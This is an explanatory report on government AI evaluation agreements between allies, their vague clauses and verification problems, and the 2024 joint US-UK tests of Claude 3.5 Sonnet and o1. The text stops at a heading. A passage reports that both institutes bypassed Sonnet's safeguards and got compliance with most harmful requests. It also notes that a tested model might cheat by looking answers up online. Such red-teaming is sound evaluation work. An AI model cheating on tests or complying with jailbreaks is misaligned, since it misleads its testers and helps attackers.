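# Joint AI model safety evaluation agreements between allied governments: what they require and how they could be verified

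## What a joint evaluation agreement is and what would have to be checked

A joint evaluation agreement is a commitment between governments to share methods or results from tests of advanced AI models, or to test such models together. Allied governments began signing these agreements in 2024, soon after several of them set up public bodies to find out whether the most capable models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The main argument for pooling this work is cost, because skilled testers are scarce and two governments that examine the same model separately pay twice for much the same knowledge. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think-tank paper published in the weeks before the testing bodies first met as a group, made economies of scale one of its main arguments. However, the models belong to companies, mostly American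 ones, that are not parties to the agreements.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop users from getting the model to provide harmful information or take harmful actions. In the most basic kind of evaluation, the tester gives the model a fixed set of questions, records the answers and scores them, using an answer key for multiple-choice questions and a written grading scheme for open ones. Another language model often scores the answers.

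*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the international network of government testing bodies (NAAIMES), covers only that kind of test. In other kinds, testers try to break through the safeguards, or give an AI agent software tools and a long task to see how far it gets. Some studies measure whether people with the model's help do a dangerous task better than people with only an internet search.

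Scores depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, or when it has longer to reason before answering. A reader therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the tester made too little effort. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score will inflate it, which NAAIMES counts among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to keep a handful of questions for first experiments, use 70 to 80% for tuning, and leave the remaining 20 to 30% untouched until the final run.

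### How much access a tester has

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three depths. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the replies. Anyone can do a limited version of this through the public interface once a model is on sale, but the safeguards hide much of what the model could do, and query limits can make the statistics poor. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore want a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. One such version is the "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. American government testers often get versions of this sort, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business.

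Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, for instance the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on chosen data. White-box access opens the internals fully. Deeper access makes testing more reliable. Charnock and colleagues point out that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. But deeper access also reveals more about the model. Word probabilities alone can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design. A developer takes this risk again if it opens the internals to a second government.

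Besides depth of access, testers need time and information, such as what the training data contained and what the developer's own tests found. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them the British government's institute, had less than a week. Both had pre-deployment access, which is permission to use a model before its public release. Governments value this kind of access most because a warning can still change the release.

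### The government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has over 100 technical staff and says it has "priority access to top models" (AI Security Institute). The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025 and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible added that the institute's work would not change.

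Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST and known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tasked it with making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, and assessing adversaries' models. An ally that works with CAISI is also working with a body charged with guarding abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

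CAISI's position has since become less settled. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reports that the center's officials were giving informal reports to a White House office.

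Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its name and made the science of measurement its stated purpose. The members have different aims for it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) includes practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" among the American aims.

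### Who controls the model

Two governments sign each of these agreements, but a third party, the developer, holds the model and decides who may test it, how deeply and for how long. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. CAISI's arrangements with developers are also voluntary, including its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

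The developer's home government does not own the model either, but it has influence. It buys from the company, writes the laws the company must follow, and can ask it to do things. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models before AISI tested them, and that AISI regained access only after 17 days.

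So the ally needs a developer that is willing and whose home government does not object. In return, the ally can offer mostly skill. Several other national institutes and evaluators in the United States use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. This exchange is somewhat reciprocal but unequal, because the ally cannot easily take back software it has already published, while the other side can end access to a model in an afternoon.

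### What the signatories can promise

The duties in a joint evaluation agreement range from weak to strong, depending on how much a party hands over and how much it must rely on the other. An agreement may include several of these duties.

1. Exchange methods. Each side passes on test questions, grading schemes, software and advice on elicitation. No model changes hands, and a partner can try the method out for itself.
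2. Exchange staff. People from one institute work for a time in the other. They pick up the things that written methods leave out, such as which tests the hosts have stopped trusting.
3. Share results. Here the developer's secrets come into play, since a result may describe an unreleased model or a hole in its safeguards. CSIS warned in 2024 that institutes might face legal limits on passing on sensitive information about models.
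4. Test jointly. Two or more institutes plan and carry out an evaluation of the same model. The word "jointly" covers very different arrangements. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, separate authority over the design of a test from control of the computers and model access it needs. An institute can write and translate the tasks while another one runs the model, and the first is then in no position to repeat the test alone.
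5. Give equal access. Each institute gets the same version of the model, at the same depth and for the same time. A government can promise to ask for this, or not to stand in its way. Unless its own law lets it instruct the developer, it cannot promise the access itself.
6. Recognise the partner's result. A government accepts the ally's test in place of its own, which is known as mutual recognition. This saves the most work, and it also removes the second test that might have caught an error in the first.

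Governments can make the same promise in a treaty, which is legally binding, or in a memorandum of understanding, which normally records only what they intend to do. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and the other side has a claim against it. A government that stops complying with a memorandum normally damages its reputation and loses goodwill. Drafters of memorandums tend to write "will" where a treaty has "shall", but a text titled "memorandum" can still be binding if its wording and circumstances show that the parties meant it to be.

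Governments have good reasons to prefer a memorandum to a treaty, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in April 2024. A memorandum needs no ratification, and officials can revise it quickly, which matters because the methods it covers may be out of date in a year. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would probably improve the tests less than one might hope, because it binds states and would affect developers only if national law required them to comply. A treaty also does not by itself give either government a way to check whether the other has kept its commitments.

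### What a partner would have to check

Verification is any process that gives one party evidence that another has done what it promised. Joint evaluations raise four questions for verification: whether the testers had the model that the company later released, whether they ran the test as they describe it, whether they shared all the relevant results, and whether each party gave the access it promised. These questions hardly arise when governments only exchange methods, but all four arise under mutual recognition, because the government that accepts the result has no test of its own to compare it with.

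The tested model can differ from the released one even when the developer acts in good faith. Developers keep changing a model in the weeks before release, and Charnock and colleagues note that the version testers receive may be too different from the one that reaches the public. Even an unchanged model can perform differently depending on how a company runs it, for example when it stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing power. NAAIMES advises testers to check early results against the developer's published scores or other published evaluations. That should catch accidental differences, but it is weak protection against a developer that wants to mislead if testers rely on the developer's own figures. An ally could rerun some of the questions on the public version after release, but the safeguards would block many of the dangerous ones, and small differences would prove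 little because a model's answers vary somewhat even at identical settings.

It is easier to check whether the testers ran the test as described, provided they kept records. NAAIMES asks for the exact model version, the company serving it, the version of the test code, all settings, and complete logs of inputs and outputs. A partner with the logs could see whether the model had cheated, for example by looking up the answers online. It could also see which prompts the testers tried and dropped, and so judge how hard they had worked at elicitation. But complete logs of a test on biological weapons are themselves dangerous, and they are the records a government will be slowest to hand over.

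Missing results are harder to check for, because nothing shows the partner that they exist. Some withholding is legitimate. In the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency but with "selective disclosure", which withholds information such as chemical and biological test data and details of how to defeat safeguards. An outsider can't tell whether a result was withheld for that reason or to spare a company embarrassment. Preregistration would help. If testers list their planned experiments before they receive the model and share the list with the partner, the partner at least knows which results should exist. The Network's members had not agreed on what evaluators should share when they met in December 2025, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open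 questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question.

Whether a promise of access can be enforced depends largely on how precisely the parties wrote it. "Access" alone is too vague, because it can mean a week with the public interface or a month with the model's internals. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about testers who work inside companies, the AI Evaluator Forum asks testers to be open about the nature of their access as well as their findings, and governments would benefit from doing the same. Each institute knows only what access it received itself, so unless the two compare notes, only the developer can tell whether a promise of equal access was kept.

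## The written agreements, clause by clause

Between April 2024 and October 2026, five pairs of allied governments made written agreements for their AI testing institutes to cooperate, and two of the pairs did so twice. None of the seven texts appears to be legally binding, so their value depends mostly on how definite the promises are and whether anyone would notice if a government stopped keeping one.

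### The US-UK memorandum of April 2024

The United States and the United Kingdom agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The full text does not appear to be public, but the UK government published a short note, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), that "summarises key elements" of the memorandum. The note gives no end date, review schedule or procedure for leaving, and readers cannot tell whether the memorandum lacks these terms or the note omits them.

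In the general clause, the institutes "intend to work closely" on an interoperable programme of work, meaning that each side can use the other's methods and results. Nearly all of the more specific clauses that follow also use "intend to".

The institutes intend first to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including "methodologies, infrastructures and processes". Taken literally, this clause is ambitious, because two institutes with the same test questions, software and rules for running a test could repeat each other's work and compare the scores. But the summary does not define when an approach counts as shared, so two institutes that used the same software with quite different prompts could fairly claim to have one.

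They also intend to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is the only clause with a number in it. It is also one that the governments could keep without much help from a company, because anyone can use a publicly accessible model. That makes it a realistic promise and a limited one. Pre-deployment access falls outside it. (The institutes did go on to test company models together, which is the subject of the next section.)

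On staff, the institutes intend only to "explore" exchanges. A single meeting about secondments would satisfy that, even if nobody ever moved desks.

The last of these clauses is the widest. The institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The word "contracts" is probably the biggest limit in the summary on what the partners owe each other. If AISI tests an unreleased model under a contract that forbids sharing the results, it can withhold them from CAISI and still comply with the memorandum. CAISI is not a party to the contract and may never have seen it, so it cannot easily tell whether the contract forbids sharing or AISI is just reluctant. A developer's contract with either government can therefore narrow what the two have promised each other. A later section covers the rules on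 what a government may pass on.

In the summary's last two clauses, the partners say they "remain committed" to making similar arrangements with other countries and intend to work with other governments on standards for AI safety testing. Britain has since made agreements with Canada and Australia, so outsiders can see that it has acted on this part of the memorandum.

### The technology deal of September 2025

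The two governments signed a second, much wider text, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology, along with smaller subjects such as 6G. This time the White House published the full text, as the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. Cooperation between the institutes is the last of eight items under AI, after joint research programmes, a partnership on space and the promotion of American and British AI exports.

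In that item, the governments intend to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes are to work towards best practices in standards and metrology (the science of measurement), improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange talent.

The deal omits the joint test and the general duty to share information that appeared in the 2024 summary. The word "safety" does not appear in its AI section, although it does in the nuclear section. The 2024 summary said the institutes would "explore" staff exchanges, whereas under the deal they are meant to carry them out. The older promises may well still apply, because the deal leaves existing agreements between the two governments unchanged, but only if the 2024 memorandum is still in force, which the public cannot check.

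Press releases about these deals tend to describe firmer commitments than the deals contain. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, the deal "commits the UK" to full independence from Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The signed text lists that target as one of several "focus areas" for collaboration and creates no legal obligations. The release also describes the partnership between the institutes as "refocused", a word that does not appear in the clause.

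The drafters avoided treaty language. They call the signatories "Participants" rather than "Parties", and the agreement becomes "operative" rather than entering into force. It creates no binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money, and all cooperation is to stay within national law and international obligations. Either side can leave by written notice. The two sides then agree on an end date, and if they cannot, the agreement is expected to end 180 days after the notice is delivered.

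A 180-day notice period offers little protection, since neither side has to do anything before or during it. At best, it gives the institutes time to finish a piece of work and bring exchanged staff home.

Unlike the 2024 summary, the deal has a timetable. A working group of ministers is to meet within six months to set priorities and oversee the joint projects. Within twelve months, and every year after that, the governments are to hold formal talks on progress. *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the transatlantic business association BritishAmerican Business, welcomed both steps and counted the six months from signing. But in the signed text both periods run from the day the deal becomes operative, which happens "alongside substantive progress being made" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. The text assigns nobody to decide when progress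 is substantive, so either government can maintain that neither period has begun.

### The pause of December 2025

The United States soon used that condition. On 15 December 2025 officials confirmed that it had suspended work on the deal, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). British officials attributed the setback to American demands in areas of trade outside the technology partnership, including food safety rules and industrial goods. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, adds Britain's online safety law and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on the British revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. Nobody seems to have objected to the evaluation clause.

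Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the legal ground in a post the next day. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes him as acting "in line with Section III" and hoping to resume once Britain had made "substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the trade deal. Section III contains the exit clause and the condition on when the tech deal becomes operative. TechInformed was surely right to connect the statement to the condition, because Kratsios mentioned trade progress and did not give the notice of leaving that would have started the 180 days.

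Kratsios's wording also differs slightly from the deal's. The signed text requires progress on the trade agreement without specifying which side must make it. In his post, only Britain has to make progress.

It is doubtful whether the deal had ever taken effect. When an MP asked in October 2025 how the government was monitoring delivery, the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to the planned working group, according to *Trade Agreements* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that reprints parliamentary answers. In another answer on the same site, from 13 November, Narayan said officials were still working "towards convening" the group. The United States may therefore have suspended something that had not formally begun, in which case it did not depart from the text.

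In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that work had tentatively restarted, with talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. Christy summarised the story for Reuters but could not verify it, and the summary does not mention the AI institutes. Six months from signing was 18 March. MPs kept asking about the working group, and in April the answer, again on Parallel Parliament, was that the governments were discussing "future governance and delivery timelines". In June, according to UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), the department referred to "ministerial-level discussions" and did not confirm that the group existed.

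The most recent account, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 27 October 2026), describes the revival as partial and the deal's future as uncertain, with no settlement on the digital tax or online safety. The British government had said in August that it was willing to discuss the tax. So the deal has not been abandoned, but outsiders cannot confirm that it is working. The two institutes may have carried on regardless under the 2024 memorandum, whose published clauses do not mention trade.

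### The American deals with Japan and South Korea

The United States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea in the last week of October 2025. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) has a clause on the institutes that is close to the British one. The differences are small, but most shift the emphasis toward promoting AI. The governments are "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, with a mission to promote AI innovation through "a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". The institutes are to study both advanced models and how particular industries use AI, "to drive continued AI adoption". The clause does not include an exchange of talent between the institutes.

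Evaluations can help promote AI adoption, since buyers want to know that a product works. But an institute's aim affects which tests it runs first. One that wants companies to adopt AI will probably start with reliability in banking or medicine, and may leave tests for biological weapons risks until later.

Unlike Britain's deal, the Japanese deal took effect on signature, so the United States cannot delay it by pointing to slow progress on trade. It also lacks the working group and yearly talks that Britain's has. The exit terms are the same, including the 180-day period.

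The South Korean deal has much the same purpose. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) says both partnerships are "refocused" on "metrology and standards innovation", and Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* likewise describes joint work by the two institutes on measurement and standards. Neither account mentions a joint test of a model. McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025) confirms that neither deal is legally binding. The best account of the exit terms is Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU to Bolster Tech and AI* (2025), a thin news item written with AI assistance. It reports that the memorandum takes effect on the last signature and that the two sides can end it by mutual decision or written notice.

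In February 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, met Kratsios, and Digital Today reported that they had agreed to launch a working group to carry out the deal. According to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026), the group is to cover AI, research security, telecommunications, biotechnology, quantum technology, space and basic research, so evaluation will have to share its time with other subjects. South Korea secured its group within four months of signing, while Britain, which had been promised one in writing, could not show one after eight months.

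### The British agreements with Australia and Canada

Britain's agreements with Australia and Canada deal only with AI and have no visible link to trade. The public source for the Australian memorandum is the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, dated 25 May 2026. The two countries "aim to" share information on new capabilities and risks and on best practices for testing. They also aim to do joint research, including on ways to measure and test for risks, and to support the Network of testing institutes.

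None of this commits anyone to testing a particular model, and it could hardly have done so while Australia was still setting up its institute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* describes an arrangement to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share "research findings", which could be much narrower than sharing the results of tests on unreleased models. In the early years most of the knowledge will presumably flow from the UK to Australia, and the Australian overview openly states the aim of building technical skill.

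Canada and Britain began in May 2024 with a ministerial statement, the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*. Its main verb is "will", the firmest in any of these texts, but the commitments that follow are often vague. For instance, the countries "will commit to creating pathways" for sharing expertise, which only promises a later commitment to create them. More concretely, the countries will put measures in place for secondments and for sharing computing power. For joint research with the Canadian institute, AISI will share its priority access to the UK AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facility for AI research.

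That last item is unusual because one named institute gives a named resource to another, and the Canadians would soon know if it did not arrive. In the other texts, both sides make the same promises in the same words, which leaves open who will give more.

In the statement, the two countries also said they were "working toward" a memorandum on AI safety. They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, but the Cabinet Office's announcement, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), does not mention a memorandum. It adds commitments to set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and to collaborate on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. The standards commitment is the closest any of the seven texts comes to mutual recognition, but a government could recognise a partner's security practices without accepting its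 test results.

The governments will also improve information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This may be the most useful clause in the renewal, because a finding about how to defeat a model's safeguards needs a secure route and the two countries already have one. But the most important exchanges will leave no public record, so outsiders may be able to check less than before, even as the partner government may be able to check more.

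The wording on evaluations is weak. The two sides are "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". In 2024 they were going to put measures in place for secondments, so the wording on staff exchanges has softened over more than two years. "Coordinated" is also looser than "joint", since two institutes that agree by phone to test different models have coordinated their evaluations without running any together.

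### The terms side by side

In the table, "not published" means that the governments have released only a summary or announcement of the agreement, which does not include the clause.

| Agreement | Duties on evaluation | Verbs | Exceptions | Review | Exit | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK memorandum, April 2024 | Shared approach; at least one joint test of a public model; staff exchange; information sharing | "intend to"; "explore" for staff | National laws and regulations; contracts | Not published | Not published | Not published |
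| US-UK technology deal, September 2025 | Best practices in measurement and standards; understanding of advanced models; talent exchange | "intend to"; "working towards" | National law; international obligations; no committed funds | Ministers' working group; yearly talks, both counted from the operative date | Written notice; 180 days if no agreed date | Progress talks between the governments |
| US-Japan technology deal, October 2025 | Best practices in measurement and standards; understanding of advanced models and industry uses | "intend to"; "working towards" | Each side's legal framework; no committed funds | None | Written notice; 180 days if no agreed date | None |
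| US-South Korea technology deal, October 2025 | Joint work on measurement and standards | "intend to" | National laws; international obligations | Working group, agreed February 2026 | Mutual decision or written notice | Working group between the governments |
| UK-Australia memorandum, May 2026 | Sharing of information and testing practice; joint research | "aim to" | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
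| UK-Canada statement, May 2024 | Sharing of expertise; secondments; shared computing | "will"; "will commit to" | None | Further talks on details | None | None |
| UK-Canada renewal, October 2026 | Regular exchanges on methods; coordinated evaluations; staff exchanges | "will"; "exploring" for evaluations and staff | "Appropriate" channels for sensitive reporting | Not published | Not published | Not published |

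The last column has the fewest entries. No public clause gives one institute the right to see the other's test logs, rerun a test, or learn which results the other has withheld. The closest provision is for a meeting at which each government describes its own progress.

### Which promises anyone could find broken

A reader can test any of these clauses by asking what evidence would show a breach. No evidence would show a breach of "work closely", since institutes that exchanged one email a year could still call their relationship close. "Explore" and "working towards" have the same problem, because they describe effort and nobody has specified how much is enough.

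The promise of at least one joint test is much easier to verify. Both institutes know whether they have tested a publicly accessible model together, and outsiders know too if the institutes publish. But the published clause sets no deadline, so while the memorandum lasts, a critic can only show that the test has not happened yet. The clause also doesn't require the institutes to publish, so an institute could claim to have done the test in private and nobody outside could contradict it.

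The information-sharing clause has a different weakness. A partner might well learn that it had not received a result, for example if the developer mentioned the test in public. But it could not show a breach without reading whatever contract the other side cited to justify withholding the result.

MPs repeatedly checked on the working group promised in the 2025 deal. This looks like the easiest promise to check because it specifies a membership and a date, but the date depended on another that nobody had fixed, so the MPs made no progress. Their questions are still the only outside check on any of these agreements that has left a clear public record. They did make the government answer, and the answers showed that it had no group to report.

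A better clause would not be hard to draft. It could read: "By 31 March, the Institutes will complete one joint test of a publicly accessible model, and will publish the date, the model version and the list of tasks." This would reveal no dangerous detail and require nothing from the developer. It would be as non-binding as the other clauses, but anyone could check on 1 April whether the institutes had done it.

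### The case for soft wording and the case against

The strongest reason for soft wording is speed. The two governments announced their institutes in November 2023 and signed a memorandum five months later, when neither institute had much of a record to base precise duties on. Canada signed its statement with Britain before it had announced the details of its institute, and Australia signed while still building one. If these governments had insisted on exact commitments, they would probably have signed nothing for another year or two. An Atlantic Council analysis made a related case for the statement of intent from the 2024 Seoul AI summit, arguing that such a statement lets institutes learn from each other and share findings, and prepares the way for sharing expertise, datasets and infrastructure.

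Flexibility also matters. An agreement that fixed the institutes' tasks in detail would have needed renegotiating when both changed their priorities in 2025. If they had promised in 2024 to run a particular set of test questions, they might now have to run a test that every leading model passes.

Secrecy is another reason for the soft wording. If the agreements publicly required the institutes to test named models by named dates, rivals would learn what the institutes were working on, and developers who had agreed to cooperate quietly would come under pressure. For weapons-related tests, even a list of tasks might reveal too much. Soft wording lets officials cooperate more than they admit, and these institutes quite possibly do.

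The case against a vague text is that an outsider cannot tell that situation from one in which nothing happens. A vague text also gives officials little help in holding the other side to it. If CAISI stopped sending results to London, AISI could complain only that the partnership had become less close. This mainly hurts the smaller partner. Fattahi saw the suspension of the 2025 deal as exposing the fragility of Britain's strategy, which was to seek American investment while keeping its own rules. Kirkwood also worries that Britain might give up powers to regulate technology to get the deal back.

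Whether a text is binding and whether it is vague are separate questions, though this debate often confuses them. Speed and flexibility are good reasons to avoid a treaty but much weaker reasons to avoid dates and numbers, because governments can revise a non-binding target with an exchange of letters. The 2024 memorandum was quick to negotiate and still contained one countable test. The need for secrecy justifies keeping results and some tasks private, but it rarely requires hiding that a test took place.

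Binding language would not have prevented the pause either. A treaty with the same trade condition would have stalled on the same day, and lawfully. If Britain had a choice, its mistake was accepting a text that made cooperation between two testing institutes depend on progress on tariffs and food standards. Japan's deal has the same legal status and much the same evaluation clause, but it came into operation when the ministers signed it.

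## The American and British joint tests of company models

By the time the United States suspended the 2025 deal, the American and British institutes had been testing company models together for more than a year. Two of those tests, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, probably left the fullest public record of two allied governments examining the same unreleased model. The reports date from November and December 2024 and use the institutes' names at the time, US AISI and UK AISI. Far stronger models have since made the scores outdated, but the reports still show how CAISI and AISI divided the work.

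### How the institutes got access

Each institute made its own arrangements with developers, and AISI started earlier. In June 2024 it tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with CAISI, according to Anthropic's model card, as quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The post's author suspected that AISI had only shallow access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The author also warned that users with more time might later bring out abilities that such a test had missed.

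CAISI followed in August 2024 by signing memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for CAISI to receive the company's major new models before and after release. CAISI also planned to advise the companies on safety improvements in close collaboration with AISI. Both companies therefore knew from the start that British officials would take part in the American work. A joint test still needed the developer's separate consent for each institute.

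### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. For comparison, they ran many of the same tests on three models already on sale: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The institutes gave Anthropic their first findings before it released the upgraded model on 22 October 2024, and published their report four weeks after the release.

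In most of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools, the model proposed a command, and the software ran the command on an isolated computer and sent back the output. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit on the number of messages.

For cyber-attacks, CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. AISI used 47 challenges of the same kind, graded by the skill a person would need. Fifteen came from a public competition, and AISI had privately commissioned or written the other 32, which makes it less likely that their answers were in the model's training data. AISI's staff also gave the agent hints or corrected its steps on three tasks it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed, but it still did not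 finish any of them.

To test software and AI development skills, CAISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which the agent tries to improve a small machine-learning system. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% matches the best human result. AISI ran 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, more than half of them adapted from the nonprofit evaluator METR. These tasks take a human expert from five minutes to 20 hours.

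In biology, CAISI tested the model on multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set about laboratory work. The model did worse than experts with doctorates on most of them. It did about as well as the experts at reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. None of the questions covered weapons. AISI also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings.

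Both institutes also tried to bypass the safeguards. CAISI used published techniques and AISI added some of its own, and each got the model to comply with most of the harmful requests. AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same of other companies' models.

The table gives the main scores from this test and the one on o1. The figure after "±" is one standard error. Here it mostly shows how much the average might have changed if the testers had picked different tasks. The error margins for AISI's cyber tests appear only in charts.

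| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: Cybench, average success per attempt | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| CAISI: Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45% ± 8.0 | 35% ± 7.6 |
| AISI: cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| AISI: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
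| CAISI: MLAgentBench | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
| AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The upgraded Sonnet was a little better than its predecessor at some tasks, but CAISI found no difference larger than the measurement error on Cybench and no statistically significant gain on MLAgentBench.

The institutes said only that they had access for "a limited period" before release. They did not state the number of days or the depth of access, although black-box access would have been enough for the tests they describe. They expected users to find better techniques than theirs, and they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the scores may understate the model's abilities. They had also tuned their agents mainly on the two Sonnets, which may have raised those models' scores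 relative to OpenAI's. AISI added that it had not run some tasks the intended number of times and might have counted some technical faults as failures by the model. The institutes wrote that nobody should read the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, mentions the two institutes' tests in a single sentence and adds that they are "not included in this report". The institutes published their findings on 18 December, so for 13 days the public knew that two governments had tested the model but not what they had found.

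This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development. They did not test safeguards, possibly because their version of o1 lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version. They added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISI on cyber-attacks, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped on biology.

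The two halves of the report give different results for o1 on cyber-attacks. In CAISI's test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including every one that any comparison model had solved and three in cryptography that none of them had. In AISI's test, it did no better than the upgraded Sonnet and perhaps slightly worse. These results are compatible, since the tasks differ and the margins of error are wide, and NIST's summary sensibly concluded that o1 was roughly level with the other models except in cryptography. Neither institute's data alone would have been good grounds for that conclusion.

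The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adjusted their prompts and helped the agent recover from errors, with mixed success. On AISI's set of tasks with deliberately faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. AISI said it did not have time to find the upper limit of o1's abilities, so these scores are better read as a minimum.

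The biology results also depended heavily on the test method. On questions about cloning DNA, o1 scored below the experts on a single try but matched them when CAISI took the model's most common answer over 20 tries. When CAISI turned some multiple-choice questions on DNA and protein sequences into open-ended ones, most scores fell. AISI again withheld its biology findings.

### What "joint" meant

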